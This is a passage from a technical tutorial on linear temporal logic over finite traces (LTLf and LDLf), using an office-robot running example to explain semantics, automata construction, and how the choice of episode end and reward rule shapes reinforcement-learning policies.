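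2. Let L consist of all traces in P together with all traces outside S. A trace in both S and L has to be in P, so the intersection of S and L is exactly P.
3. L is a liveness property. If a prefix has a continuation that satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, the prefix refutes P, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

For ¬wet U coffee, a prefix refutes the formula exactly when it contains a wet step with no coffee at or before that step. S therefore consists of the traces on which the robot stays dry until it delivers coffee or stays dry forever, which is ¬wet W coffee. L consists of the traces outside S, where the robot gets wet before delivering any coffee, and the traces that satisfy the formula. Together, these are all the traces on which the robot ever gets wet or delivers coffee, so L is F(coffee ∨ wet).

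Both papers give the simpler split for until formulas:

¬wet U coffee = (¬wet W coffee) ∧ F coffee

This is also correct, because once the weak until formula has ruled out a wet step before the coffee, only delivering coffee can satisfy F(coffee ∨ wet). The split is therefore not unique, and the construction produces the weakest liveness half that gives the original formula when combined with S.

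The trace {wet}, {coffee}, { }, … violates only the safety half, and an observer knows this at step 0. The trace { }, { }, … violates only the liveness half. This violation does not happen at any particular step, so an agent that waits to see a violation before counting the run as a failure will never count it as one.

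## What changes when the trace is finite?

When a run ends, every formula about it has a definite truth value. If the office robot's shift stops after step 5, F coffee is true if the robot has delivered coffee by then and false otherwise. LTLf interprets LTL formulas over finite traces in this way. Researchers in planning and business processes were already using such interpretations when De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, compared them with the infinite-trace interpretation and found that some familiar formulas mean something quite different on finite traces.

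### Truth on a finite trace

The syntax is that of LTL. Let the trace have steps 0 to n, with at least one step. Propositions, ¬ and ∧ work as before, but the temporal operators range only over steps up to n:

- X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if there is some j with i ≤ j ≤ n such that ψ is true at step j and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
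- F φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step from i to n, and G φ if φ is true at every step from i to n.

On a finite trace, X is a "strong" next because it requires a next step to exist. At the last step, X dock and X ¬dock are both false, whereas on an infinite trace exactly one of them is true. ¬X¬φ is therefore no longer equivalent to X φ, and it defines a second operator, the weak next, written N φ. N φ is true at step i if i is the last step or φ is true at step i + 1. The formula last = ¬X⊤ means that there is no next step, so it is true only at step n. On infinite traces last is never true, and N means the same as X.

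Suppose the robot's trace is {dock}, {request}, { }, {wet}, {coffee}, {dock}. X dock is true at step 4 and false at step 5, and N wet is false at step 4 and true at step 5.

The choice between X and N matters whenever a requirement can apply at the last step. To forbid two wet steps in a row, a designer might write G(wet → X ¬wet). On finite traces this formula also forbids ending on a wet step, while G(wet → N ¬wet) allows it. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) mentions two extreme cases. GX φ is false on every finite trace because X φ fails at the last step, and FN φ is true on every finite trace because N φ holds there.

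*A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposes a grammar for software tools that uses plain X for the weak next and X[!] for the strong one. If a paper writes X for the strong next, a formula copied from it into a tool that follows this grammar can change meaning without causing an error.

### Why GF and FG collapse

On finite traces, GF a and FG a both mean that a is true at the last step.

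- GF a requires F a at every step, including step n. Only step n remains at that point, so a must be true there. Conversely, if a is true at step n, then F a is true at every step, because step n is never earlier.
- FG a requires a step from which a stays true to the end, so a must be true at step n. Conversely, if a is true at step n, then G a is true at step n, which is enough for FG a.

In LTLf, GF a and FG a are both equivalent to F(last ∧ a), so De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting F and G directly is pointless. On a 100-step trace, a robot that stays at its dock until it leaves at the last step violates GF dock, while a robot that wanders until it returns at the last step satisfies FG dock. The patrol formula GF mail ∧ GF desk requires the robot to be in both places at the last step.

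The collapse also creates equivalences that fail on infinite traces. For example, FG(mail ∨ desk) becomes equivalent to FG mail ∨ FG desk, since both depend only on the last step. On an infinite trace, a robot that alternates between the two places satisfies the first formula but not the second. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) studies when equivalences carry over between finite and infinite traces.

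G(request → F coffee) does not collapse, because an implication separates G from F. It means that coffee follows every request before the trace ends, which is true exactly when there are no requests or the robot delivers coffee at or after the last one. The formula's truth value can change back and forth as the trace grows. For example, it is false on {request}, true on {request}, {coffee}, and false again on {request}, {coffee}, {request}.

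Response formulas that are harmless individually can contradict each other on finite traces. Here is another attempt at a patrol:

F mail ∧ G(mail → F desk) ∧ G(desk → F mail) ∧ G(¬mail ∨ ¬desk)

Each visit to the mail room must lead to a later visit to the desk, and vice versa, so no visit can be the last. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) gives a formula of this form that some infinite trace satisfies but no finite trace does.

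The table compares the two readings for the goal types from the previous section, with the rule about wet steps added.

| Goal | Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬wet | the robot is never on wet floor | the robot stays dry up to the last step |
| Reaching | F coffee | the robot delivers coffee, however late | the robot delivers coffee by the last step |
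| Reach-avoid | ¬wet U coffee | the robot delivers coffee and is dry before that | the same, with delivery by the last step |
| Ordered visits | F(mail ∧ XF desk) | a visit to the desk follows one to the mail room | the same, with both visits by the last step |
| Response | G(request → F coffee) | coffee follows every request | coffee follows every request by the last step |
| Recurrence | GF dock | the robot is at the dock infinitely often | the robot is at the dock at the last step |
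| Persistence | FG dock | from some step on, the robot never leaves the dock | the robot is at the dock at the last step |
| Next step | G(wet → X ¬wet) | there are never two wet steps in a row | there are never two wet steps in a row, and the last step is dry |

### What LTLf can express

LTLf can express exactly the properties of finite traces that first-order logic can express, with variables that stand for steps. A first-order formula can compare steps with < and mention which propositions are true at them. The response formula becomes

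∀x (request(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ coffee(y)))

De Giacomo and Vardi translate every LTLf operator in this style. For example, φ U ψ at step x becomes the statement that ψ is true at some step y ≥ x and φ is true at every step z with x ≤ z < y. The converse, that every first-order property has an LTLf formula, follows from a 1980 theorem by Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi.

Star-free regular expressions have the same expressive power as LTLf. An ordinary regular expression describes a set of finite sequences using union, concatenation and repetition (the star). A star-free expression cannot use repetition but may use complement, meaning "all traces except these". For example, G ¬wet can be written as a star-free expression for all traces except those that consist of anything, then a wet step, then anything. "Anything" can be written without a star as the complement of the empty set.

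Some repetition cannot be removed in this way. No LTLf formula is true on exactly the traces with an even number of steps, although a DFA with two states can check this. (LDLf adds regular expressions to the logic and closes the gap.)

### Checking whether any trace satisfies a formula

The contradictory patrol formula shows why a designer might want to check that at least one finite trace satisfies a specification. This problem is PSPACE-complete, like its counterpart for LTL, meaning that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula and that every other problem solvable with polynomial memory reduces to it.

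For the upper bound, De Giacomo and Vardi translate LTLf into LTL. They add a proposition, *tail*, that is true from step 0 up to some step and false forever after. The translation restricts X and U to steps at which *tail* is true, so the rest of the infinite trace has no effect. Any method for LTL then solves the LTLf problem.

The lower bound for LTLf satisfiability comes from encoding a planning problem as a formula. In the planning language STRIPS, each action has preconditions and a list of facts that it makes true or false. The formula G(X deliver → holding), for example, requires the robot to be holding a cup just before it delivers one. Further formulas describe the effects of each action, keep all other facts unchanged, allow one action per step and fix the initial situation. Some finite trace satisfies the conjunction of these formulas and F goal exactly when a plan exists. Since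 STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete, LTLf satisfiability is PSPACE-hard.

A finite trace can still be long. For example, a short set of formulas over 20 propositions can describe a binary counter and require it to reach its highest value, which takes about a million steps.

### From a formula to a DFA

De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm that builds an automaton directly from an LTLf formula. Each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The algorithm separates what has to be true now from what has to be true next, using two rules:

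- F ψ holds if ψ holds now or XF ψ does.
- G ψ holds if ψ holds now and NG ψ does.

At the last step, X fails and N succeeds. For φ = G(request → F coffee), the construction works as follows:

1. The starting state is {φ}.
2. A step without a request, or with both a request and coffee, leads back to {φ}.
3. A step with a request but no coffee leads to {φ, F coffee}.
4. From {φ, F coffee}, a step with coffee leads to {φ}. Any other step changes nothing.

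The automaton accepts if the trace ends in {φ}, because the only remaining requirement comes from a weak next. It rejects if the trace ends in {φ, F coffee}, because a strong next is unfulfilled. These are the states "nobody waiting" and "someone waiting" from the first section.

A formula of length m has at most about m subformulas, so there are up to 2^m sets of them. The automaton is also nondeterministic in general, meaning that it may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. For example, F(mail ∧ X…X desk) with ten X's requires a visit to the desk exactly ten steps after some visit to the mail room. A nondeterministic automaton can branch at each mail room visit and count ten steps from there, which takes 12 states. A DFA has to track whether the robot was in the mail room at each of the last ten steps, which takes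 at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

The usual conversion, the subset construction, creates one DFA state for each set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in. This is a second exponential step, so the DFA can have on the order of 2^(2^m) states.

Any algorithm that translates formulas to DFAs must take doubly exponential time on some of them. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, study a game in which the agent controls some propositions and an adversarial environment controls the rest. The agent needs a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. Given a DFA for the formula, the agent can find its winning states in time linear in the size of the DFA, by starting with the accepting states and repeatedly adding those from which it can force a move into the set. But the paper also proves that the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard,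 so solving it from the formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. If an algorithm could always build the DFA in singly exponential time, the agent could solve the game in singly exponential time too, which contradicts the hardness result.

The formulas in the table above are far from the worst case, since their DFAs have only two or three states each. DFAs usually grow large when many such formulas are combined. If ten people can each request coffee and must each receive their own cup, the DFA needs a state for every possible set of people waiting, which is again 1,024 states.

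### Why planning and reinforcement learning adopted it

A plan is usually a finite sequence of actions, so its trace is finite. PDDL 3.0, the 2006 version of the standard planning language, has constraints such as "always" and "sometime after" that apply to the course of a plan. These constraints translate into LTLf. Business process researchers use LTLf for procedures that terminate, such as handling an order.

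Finite traces also simplify the automata. A product MDP normally uses a deterministic automaton, because the memory state should depend on what has happened so far, not on a guess about the future. For finite traces, the subset construction produces one, and an efficient algorithm then reduces it to the unique smallest DFA. For infinite traces, making a Büchi automaton deterministic can require a different acceptance condition, as it does for FG dock. The 2015 paper reported that no good algorithms existed for this determinization step, and in August 2026 Weinhuber and colleagues still described it as notoriously difficult. But they also noted that the best tools for LTL synthesis now avoid it by first rewriting the formula into a normal form.

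LTLf has a practical advantage over LTL, although synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both. Part of that advantage comes from some formulas requiring less on finite traces. For example, FG dock has a two-state DFA in LTLf because it no longer requires the agent to stay at the dock.

Reinforcement learning often takes place in episodes that end, which suits LTLf, though someone still has to decide when an episode ends and when to give the reward. Shao adds that many researchers restricted themselves to finite variants of LTL because infinite-horizon properties are difficult to learn. The approach is still common in 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses LTLf because it handles finite traces without a fixed maximum length. *DeepDFA* (2026) uses LTLf and DFAs for tasks with non-Markovian rewards. *Do It for HER* (2026)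 starts with formulas in a richer, first-order temporal logic, replaces their first-order conditions with atomic propositions, translates the resulting LTLf formula into a DFA, and uses the DFA to build the product MDP.

### Insensitivity to infiniteness

Much existing software works with LTL over infinite traces, and researchers have often used it for finite traces. In 2006, van der Aalst and Pesic proposed a way to do this for DECLARE, a system that describes business processes with temporal constraints. They added an invisible activity, *end*, which must eventually happen and then repeat forever, so that an ordinary LTL tool can process the result.

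De Giacomo and colleagues show that an LTLf formula's truth value can change when the formula is read as LTL and the finite trace is extended with infinitely many steps in which only the proposition `end` is true. They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if its truth value stays the same under this change for every finite trace.

| Formula | On a finite trace | On the same trace followed by {end} forever | Insensitive? |
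|---|---|---|---|
| F coffee | the robot delivers coffee | the same | yes |
| G(request → F coffee) | coffee follows every request | the same | yes |
| G ¬wet | the robot stays dry | the same | yes |
| G dock | the robot is always at the dock | always false | no |
| F ¬dock | the robot leaves the dock at some step | always true | no |
| GF dock | the robot is at the dock at the last step | always false | no |
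| G(wet → X ¬wet) | no two wet steps in a row, and the last step is dry | no two wet steps in a row | no |
| G(wet → N ¬wet) | no two wet steps in a row | the same | yes |

The sensitive formulas fail for two reasons. Some, such as G dock and F ¬dock, change value once every proposition is false. In the rule about wet steps, the strong next fails at the end of the finite trace but succeeds once {end} follows. Formulas that wait for something to become true, or that impose a requirement only when something is true, are usually insensitive if they don't place a requirement on the next step that false propositions can meet. Combining insensitive formulas with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another insensitive formula.

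There is also a mechanical test. A translation restricts every temporal operator in φ to the steps before end. An LTL tool then checks whether φ and its translation agree on all traces of the padded kind. De Giacomo and colleagues ran this test on the 18 standard DECLARE patterns and report that all but one are insensitive. The exception is meant to forbid b immediately after a, like the wet-step rule with X. Replacing the strong next with the weak one repairs it. (The paper prints this pattern with "if and only if", but its counterexample works only with "if … then".)

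At least one more pattern, alternate precedence, fails the definition as printed. For the robot, it requires a fresh request before every cup:

(¬coffee W request) ∧ G(coffee → X(¬coffee W request))

On the trace {request}, {coffee}, the robot does what the designer wants, but the formula is false because X requires a next step and the trace ends with coffee. The same trace satisfies the formula if it is followed by {end} forever. An agent trained on the finite reading would have to wait one step after its last delivery. The weak next solves this problem too.

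Insensitivity concerns only traces that end. The contradictory patrol formula is insensitive because it is false on every finite trace and every padded one, yet some infinite traces satisfy it. Other researchers had proposed keeping a formula's Büchi automaton and treating its accepting states as the final states of a finite automaton. For the patrol formula, this automaton would accept some finite traces even though no finite trace satisfies the formula.

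Another way to extend a finite trace is to repeat its last set forever. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this suitable when the propositions describe states, and their own method more natural when the propositions describe actions. Repetition preserves the truth value of every formula without X or N, including GF dock and G dock, because each subformula has the same value at the last step and at all its copies. The same holds in environments where a run that gets stuck stays in its final state forever. Repetition can change the value of a formula with X. On the one-step trace {mail, desk}, F(mail ∧ XF desk) is false because there is no next step, but it becomes true if the robot stays at the hatch forever.

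Neither kind of padding describes a robot that keeps working after its training episode ends. The episode is then only a prefix, which can show that F coffee holds but never that G ¬wet or G(request → F coffee) holds. The response formula may be false on the episode simply because the episode stopped while the robot was carrying the cup.

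## When does the episode end, and when is the reward paid?

The truth value of G(request → F coffee) can change back and forth as the trace grows, and the semantics of LTLf don't determine where the robot's episode ends. Anyone training an agent with the formula has to decide what ends the trace and at which steps the agent receives a reward. Both decisions can change the best policy.

### What ends the trace

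An episode can end because the environment has reached a state where nothing more can happen, because a time limit stops the run, or because the agent chooses to stop. Suppose a robot's task is G ¬wet, and it receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the formula is true. It starts on dry floor in a corridor with a leaking pipe. If it stays there, each later step has a 1 per cent chance of wet floor. It can instead cross a hall to a room that is always dry. Crossing takes one step and has a 10 per cent chance of wet floor. With n steps to go, staying satisfies the formula with probability 0.99ⁿ, and crossing at once satisfies it with probability 0.9.

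| What ends the trace | Stay in the corridor | Cross to the dry room | Stop at step 0 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment: the shift is over after 100 more steps | 0.37 | 0.90 | not possible | cross |
| A time limit of 10 more steps | 0.904 | 0.90 | not possible | stay |
| The robot, at any point in a 100-step shift | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 | stop at once |

In the first row, the trace is complete when it ends, so the truth value of the formula describes the whole run. But if the environment ends the episode when the robot falls down the stairwell, a robot that falls without ever getting wet satisfies G ¬wet. To rule this out, the designer needs another proposition and a formula such as G(¬wet ∧ ¬fallen).

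If the time limit in the second row is a real deadline, staying is correct. The robot's state then has to include the time left, because the robot should stay with ten steps left and cross with eleven. But a limit often exists only so that training runs can restart. If the robot will later work 100-step shifts, it will get wet in 63 per cent of them by following the policy that looks best in training.

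In the third row the robot satisfies the formula with certainty by doing nothing, because a trace needs only one step and the first step is dry. The robot can also satisfy G(request → F coffee) by stopping before anyone asks. More generally, an agent that can stop at any time succeeds if it reaches any prefix on which the formula is true. That suits F coffee, but it makes G ¬wet trivial.

Restricting when the agent can stop helps with some formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues (2014) describe a business-process system, DECLARE, in which an execution can end only if the trace so far satisfies every constraint. A constraint not yet satisfied is "pending". Under this rule the robot could not quit while someone was waiting for coffee, but it could still quit at step 0, when nothing is pending. To prevent this, the designer has to include the work in the task, for example as G ¬wet ∧ F coffee, and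 the robot will then stop after one cup.

### Three payment rules on one trace

The DFA for G(request → F coffee) has the two memory states from the first section:

| Memory state | Accepting? | Moves to the other state on | Stays put on |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody waiting (start) | yes | a request without coffee | anything else |
| someone waiting | no | coffee | anything else |

After each step, the memory state shows whether the formula is true on the prefix so far. On the five prefixes of the trace { }, {request}, { }, {coffee}, {request}, the formula is true, false, false, true and false. The last three columns give the reward under three rules a designer might choose, with a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula.

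| Step | True propositions | Memory after the step | Reward at the end only | Reward at every satisfying prefix | Reward at the first satisfying prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nobody waiting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | request | someone waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | none | someone waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | coffee | nobody waiting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | request | someone waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
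| Total | | | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Under the first rule the robot earns nothing, because a request came in at the last step. A robot that ignored both requests would also have earned nothing. If requests arrive at random until the end, the reward depends largely on whether one happens to arrive in the final few steps.

The second rule gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step at which nobody is waiting. This encourages fast delivery, although the formula sets no deadline. If the coffee had come at step 2, the total would have been 3. The rule also gives the robot a reason to avoid requests, for instance by parking where nobody can reach the button.

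Under the third rule, the robot gets the reward at step 0, before it has done anything. Every policy receives the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. The rule has the same effect as letting the robot choose when to stop and rewarding it at the end, since in both cases the robot needs only one satisfying prefix.

On the same trace, the three rules give rewards of 1, 2 and 1 for F coffee, and 1, 5 and 1 for G ¬wet. The third rule works well for F coffee because the first satisfying prefix ends with the delivery. The second rule makes the most sense for G ¬wet because it rewards every further dry step and removes the incentive to stop at step 0.

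### Formula–reward pairs

The second rule is the one that Brafman and colleagues use for their non-Markovian rewards. Written out for pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ) of formulas and numbers, the reward after each step is:

R(prefix) = the sum of rᵢ over every i such that the prefix satisfies φᵢ

With the single pair (G(request → F coffee), 1) and γ = 0.9, the discounted return on the trace above is 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73.

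The product MDP has states of the form (q₁, …, qₘ, s), where s is a state of the environment and qᵢ is a state of the smallest DFA for φᵢ. The agent receives rᵢ whenever the new qᵢ is accepting, even if the DFA was already in an accepting state.

Brafman and colleagues call this model equivalent to the original because it meets three conditions, which they take from Bacchus and colleagues:

1. Each environment state has a starting counterpart in the product, with every DFA in its initial state, and mapping that counterpart back gives the same environment state.
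2. If the environment can move from s to s′ under some action, then every product state that contains s has exactly one successor that contains s′, and the move has the same probability.
3. Matching runs earn the same rewards.

The first two follow from the construction. The third holds because a DFA is in an accepting state after a prefix exactly when the prefix satisfies its formula. To use a policy from the product in the original environment, the agent runs the DFAs on its history and looks up the action for the resulting memory states and s.

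A learning agent doesn't need to know the formulas or the transition probabilities. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) shows that standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply if the agent observes the memory states alongside its own state. The formulas can even refer to facts that the agent cannot perceive. In the paper's example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors. The robot has no access to the guests' ages, but a separate device does. The device tracks the formula, gives the extra reward, and passes its memory state to the robot. When an episode ends, the next one begins a new trace, so the DFAs return to their initial states.

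Although the definition pays at every satisfying prefix, a designer can obtain other payment schedules by changing the formula. The proposition last is useful here, because it refers to the last step of the prefix under evaluation and not to the end of the episode. Suppose the robot delivers cups at steps 4, 7 and 9 of a ten-step trace:

| Formula, with a reward of 1 | Steps at which the robot earns it | Total |
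|---|---|---|
| F coffee | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
| F(coffee ∧ last) | 4, 7, 9 | 3 |
| ¬coffee U (coffee ∧ last) | 4 | 1 |

If a designer writes F coffee and expects the robot to be rewarded once, the robot is instead rewarded six times. The robot then has a strong incentive to deliver the first cup early and no incentive to deliver another.

For a reward that depends only on the complete trace, Brafman and colleagues add an action *stop* and a proposition *done*. The only effect of *stop* is to make *done* true, after which no further action is possible. Each formula must then include the requirement that *done* has become true. An agent under this scheme has to make its formulas true all at the same moment, since it gets no credit for a formula that was true earlier. (The paper writes the new formula as done ∧ φ. Evaluated at the first step, where *done* is still false, this would never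 pay, and F done ∧ φ expresses the intention.)

The extra action also adds one step to the trace, and this step repeats the last set with *done* added. Like the padding in the previous section, this can change the value of formulas that contain X.

### Rewards for verdicts that may still change

When the reward depends on the complete trace, it comes as a surprise to the agent at the moment it stops, and Brafman and colleagues suggested that monitors could provide earlier guidance. A monitor is a program that follows a run and reports on a formula as the run unfolds. Monitoring research on finite traces distinguishes four verdicts on the trace so far:

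- temporarily true: the trace satisfies the formula, but some continuation does not
- temporarily false: the trace does not satisfy the formula, but some continuation does
- permanently true: the trace and all its continuations satisfy the formula
- permanently false: neither the trace nor any continuation satisfies it

Exactly one verdict applies at each step, and a permanent verdict never changes. The verdict depends on the current DFA state and the states reachable from it. If all of these are accepting, for example, the formula is permanently true. The two states of the response DFA are reachable from each other, so its verdicts are always temporary.

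De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, assign a number to each verdict. A monitoring reward is a tuple (φ, r, c, s, f), and at every step the agent receives r (reward) if φ is temporarily true, c (cost) if it is temporarily false, s (success) if it is permanently true, and f (failure) if it is permanently false. With r = 1 and c = −1 for the response formula, the agent receives 1, −1, −1, 1 and −1 on our five-step trace, for a total of −1. An ordinary pair (φ, r) is the special case (φ, r, 0, r, 0).

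They use monitoring rewards to restate several standard test problems:

| Problem | Formula | r | c | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive up a hill | F goal | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright | G ¬failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff Walking: reach a goal beside a cliff | ¬cliff U goal | 0 | −1 | 1 | −100 |
| Taxi: pick up and drop off a passenger | F(pickup ∧ F dropoff) | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

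The Cart Pole formula has the same form as G ¬wet. The problem's reward of 1 per step keeps agents from simply stopping, because ending the episode early forfeits the later rewards.

Since the agent keeps receiving s or f at every step after a permanent verdict, the total depends on what ends the episode. The Taxi specification gives 20 if the episode ends at the drop-off, but 200 if it runs for nine more steps. Ending the episode at the verdict can also make failure more rewarding than success. Suppose the robot trains on (¬wet U coffee, 0, −1, 1, f) without discounting, and can deliver coffee at step 12 at the earliest. If the delivery ends the episode, the robot earns −12 + 1 = −11. If stepping into a puddle also ends the episode, and there is one a step away, the robot can earn −1 + f instead, so it heads for the puddle whenever f is above −10. If the episode always runs on to step 100,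 f = −1 is enough to deter it, because the robot then receives that penalty a hundred times.

Temporary and permanent verdicts are easy to confuse. The Taxi problem also has a penalty of 10 for each illegal pick-up or drop-off, which De Giacomo and colleagues write as (F bad, −10, 0, 0, 0). This specification never penalizes the agent, because the −10 applies only when the formula is temporarily true. F bad is temporarily false until the first illegal action and permanently true from then on. Moving −10 to the place of s would penalize the agent at every step after its first mistake. The specification (F(bad ∧ last), −10, 0, 0, 0) gives the intended penalty, since its formula is temporarily true at exactly the steps where the agent makes an illegal pick-up or drop-off.

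Monitoring rewards need no more memory than a plain reward for φ, because the DFA for φ already distinguishes the four verdicts. When there are several formulas, the 2020 paper also saves memory by merging their automata into a single machine, called a reward transducer, that outputs only the total reward. For example, with the pairs (φ, 1) and (¬φ, 1), the robot earns 1 at every step whatever it does, so the merged machine needs only one memory state, whereas the product MDP of Brafman and colleagues keeps track of φ. The merged machine is never larger than the separate automata and is sometimes exponentially smaller.

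### When the trace is only a beginning

A time limit that exists for convenience leaves a trace that would have gone on. Hardware engineers have the same problem when they test a chip in simulation, because the test stops but the chip would not have. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, propose three views of such a trace, which differ in how they resolve doubt:

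- The weak view counts a formula as true unless something has already gone wrong.
- The strong view counts it as true only if everything needed to establish it has already happened.
- The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace semantics of the previous section.

The weak view makes every operator weak, so U behaves like W and X behaves like N. The strong view makes every operator strong, so W behaves like U and N behaves like X. Negating a formula switches between these two views. A formula true in the strong view is also true in the neutral view, and a formula true in the neutral view is also true in the weak view. All three views agree on infinite traces.

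The table applies the views to {request}, { }, a trace on which someone asks for coffee and the simulation stops one step later.

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong | Monitoring verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬wet | true | true | false | temporarily true |
| F coffee | true | false | false | temporarily false |
| G(request → F coffee) | true | false | false | temporarily false |
| F request | true | true | true | permanently true |
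| G ¬request | false | false | false | permanently false |

In these examples, the verdict is temporary exactly when the weak and strong views disagree. This does not hold in general, because the views depend on the formula's syntax. For example, F(wet ∧ ¬wet) is true in the weak view on every finite trace, because in that view any F formula might still come true later. But no continuation can satisfy it, so a monitor reports it as permanently false.

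Eisner and colleagues recommend the strong view for tests that should run until the output is confirmed, and the weak view for a checker that runs alongside a test without controlling its length. Neither view is a safe basis for rewards on its own. If the agent earns a reward whenever the weak view counts the formula as true at the cut, a robot with the task F coffee can collect it by standing still until time runs out. Under the strong view, a robot with the task G ¬wet never earns anything. Instead of judging the formula true or false at the cut, a learning algorithm can also use its own estimate of the reward still to come from the product state where the cut fell.

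The paper adds an operator for interruptions, trunc_w, which suits an agent that people can switch off. The formula φ trunc_w alarm is true if φ is true, or if the alarm sounds at some step and φ is true in the weak view on the trace before that step. On the trace {request}, {alarm}, the formula G(request → F coffee) trunc_w alarm is true, because the alarm cancels the outstanding order. On the trace {wet}, {alarm}, the formula G ¬wet trunc_w alarm is false, because the robot got wet before the alarm. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) reports that such semantics have also proved useful for monitoring cyber-physical systems, and extends them to traces with missing segments.

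Recent reinforcement learning papers mostly settle the matter by convention. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* trains models on recorded runs that each close with an explicit end marker. A trace without the marker counts as incomplete, and therefore as not satisfying the formula. This is stricter than the strong view, since a run without the marker fails F coffee even if the robot has already delivered the cup. The paper lists consistent handling of the end of an episode among its contributions, because the data, the automaton and the training loss could otherwise treat different steps as the last. The model predicts the end marker like any other part of the run, so in principle it can raise its satisfaction rate on a formula like G ¬wet by predicting shorter runs. The training objective also includes a term that keeps the model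 close to the recorded data, which should limit this.

In *Do It for HER*, an episode succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal within the time limit, so a run cut off one step short of the goal counts the same as one that never moved. The reward is 0 or 1 at each step, and on the harder parking tasks the standard algorithm learned no successful policy. The paper adds two kinds of artificial experience. The first copies each recorded step for every other memory state of the DFA, as if the agent had been at a different stage of the task. The second relabels the place where a run ended as its goal, so a run that missed the time limit becomes an example of reaching a different goal. On the hardest parking task, the agent learned a successful policy only with both kinds.

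Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use a quantitative version of LTLf, in which a formula can be satisfied to a degree. They build monitors that give the agent dense rewards during the run. On a long task, the agent then gets feedback on partial progress, whereas a true-or-false reward might stay at zero until the time limit.

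## What does LDLf add to LTLf?

A two-state DFA can check whether a trace has an even number of steps, but no LTLf formula can. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which allows regular expressions inside formulas, to express such properties.

### What LTLf cannot say

To see why LTLf cannot express even length, consider traces on which no proposition is ever true, such as { }, { }, { }. Here the truth value of a formula at a step depends only on how many steps remain, and for every LTLf formula this value stops changing once enough steps remain:

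- A proposition is always false.
- If the values of φ and ψ settle, so do those of ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and X φ.
- Once φ and ψ have settled, φ U ψ is true if ψ is true, and false if both are false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the value it had with one step fewer, so it no longer changes.

An LTLf formula therefore has the same truth value on all sufficiently long traces of this kind, whereas "the length is even" keeps alternating between true and false as the length increases. The argument also works if every step has some other fixed set of propositions.

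LTLf cannot express strict alternation either, for the same reason, if the two events can coincide. Suppose the office robot must be in the mail room at step 0, at the front desk at step 1, and keep alternating in this way, finishing at the desk. If the two areas don't overlap, LTLf can express this as mail ∧ G(mail → X desk) ∧ G(desk → N mail), because the robot's position determines whose turn it is. But at the hatch, mail and desk are both true, so the position no longer determines the turn. A robot that spends its whole shift there satisfies the task exactly when the number of steps is even, so no LTLf formula expresses the task.

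### Syntax and semantics

LDLf borrows its syntax from propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. It has two kinds of expression, formulas φ and path expressions ρ:

φ ::= ⊤ | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | ⟨ρ⟩φ

ρ ::= b | φ? | ρ₁ + ρ₂ | ρ₁; ρ₂ | ρ∗

Here b is a condition on a single step, such as mail ∧ ¬wet, and the condition true holds at every step. A path expression describes a stretch of the trace. The definition below is from *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018). A trace with steps 0 to n has positions 0 to n + 1, with position n + 1 just after the last step.

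- b matches from i to i + 1 if step i exists and b is true there.
- φ? (a test) matches from i to i if φ is true at i. It checks something without using up a step.
- ρ₁ + ρ₂ (choice) matches wherever ρ₁ or ρ₂ does.
- ρ₁; ρ₂ (sequence) matches from i to j if ρ₁ matches from i to some k and ρ₂ from k to j.
- ρ∗ (repetition) matches from i to j if zero or more matches of ρ in a row lead from i to j.

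The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at i if ρ matches from i to at least one position where φ is true. The formula [ρ]φ, short for ¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ, is true at i if φ is true at every position to which ρ matches from i, so it is also true if ρ doesn't match at all. For example, [true∗; request]⟨true∗⟩coffee means that every request is followed by coffee at a later step. A proposition p on its own is short for ⟨p⟩⊤. The formula end = [true]⊥, where ⊥ is ¬⊤, means that no step is left, so it is true only at position n + 1.

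| LTLf | LDLf |
|---|---|
| X a | ⟨true⟩a |
| F a | ⟨true∗⟩a |
| G a | ⟨a∗⟩end |
| a U b | ⟨a∗⟩b |
| last | ⟨true⟩end |

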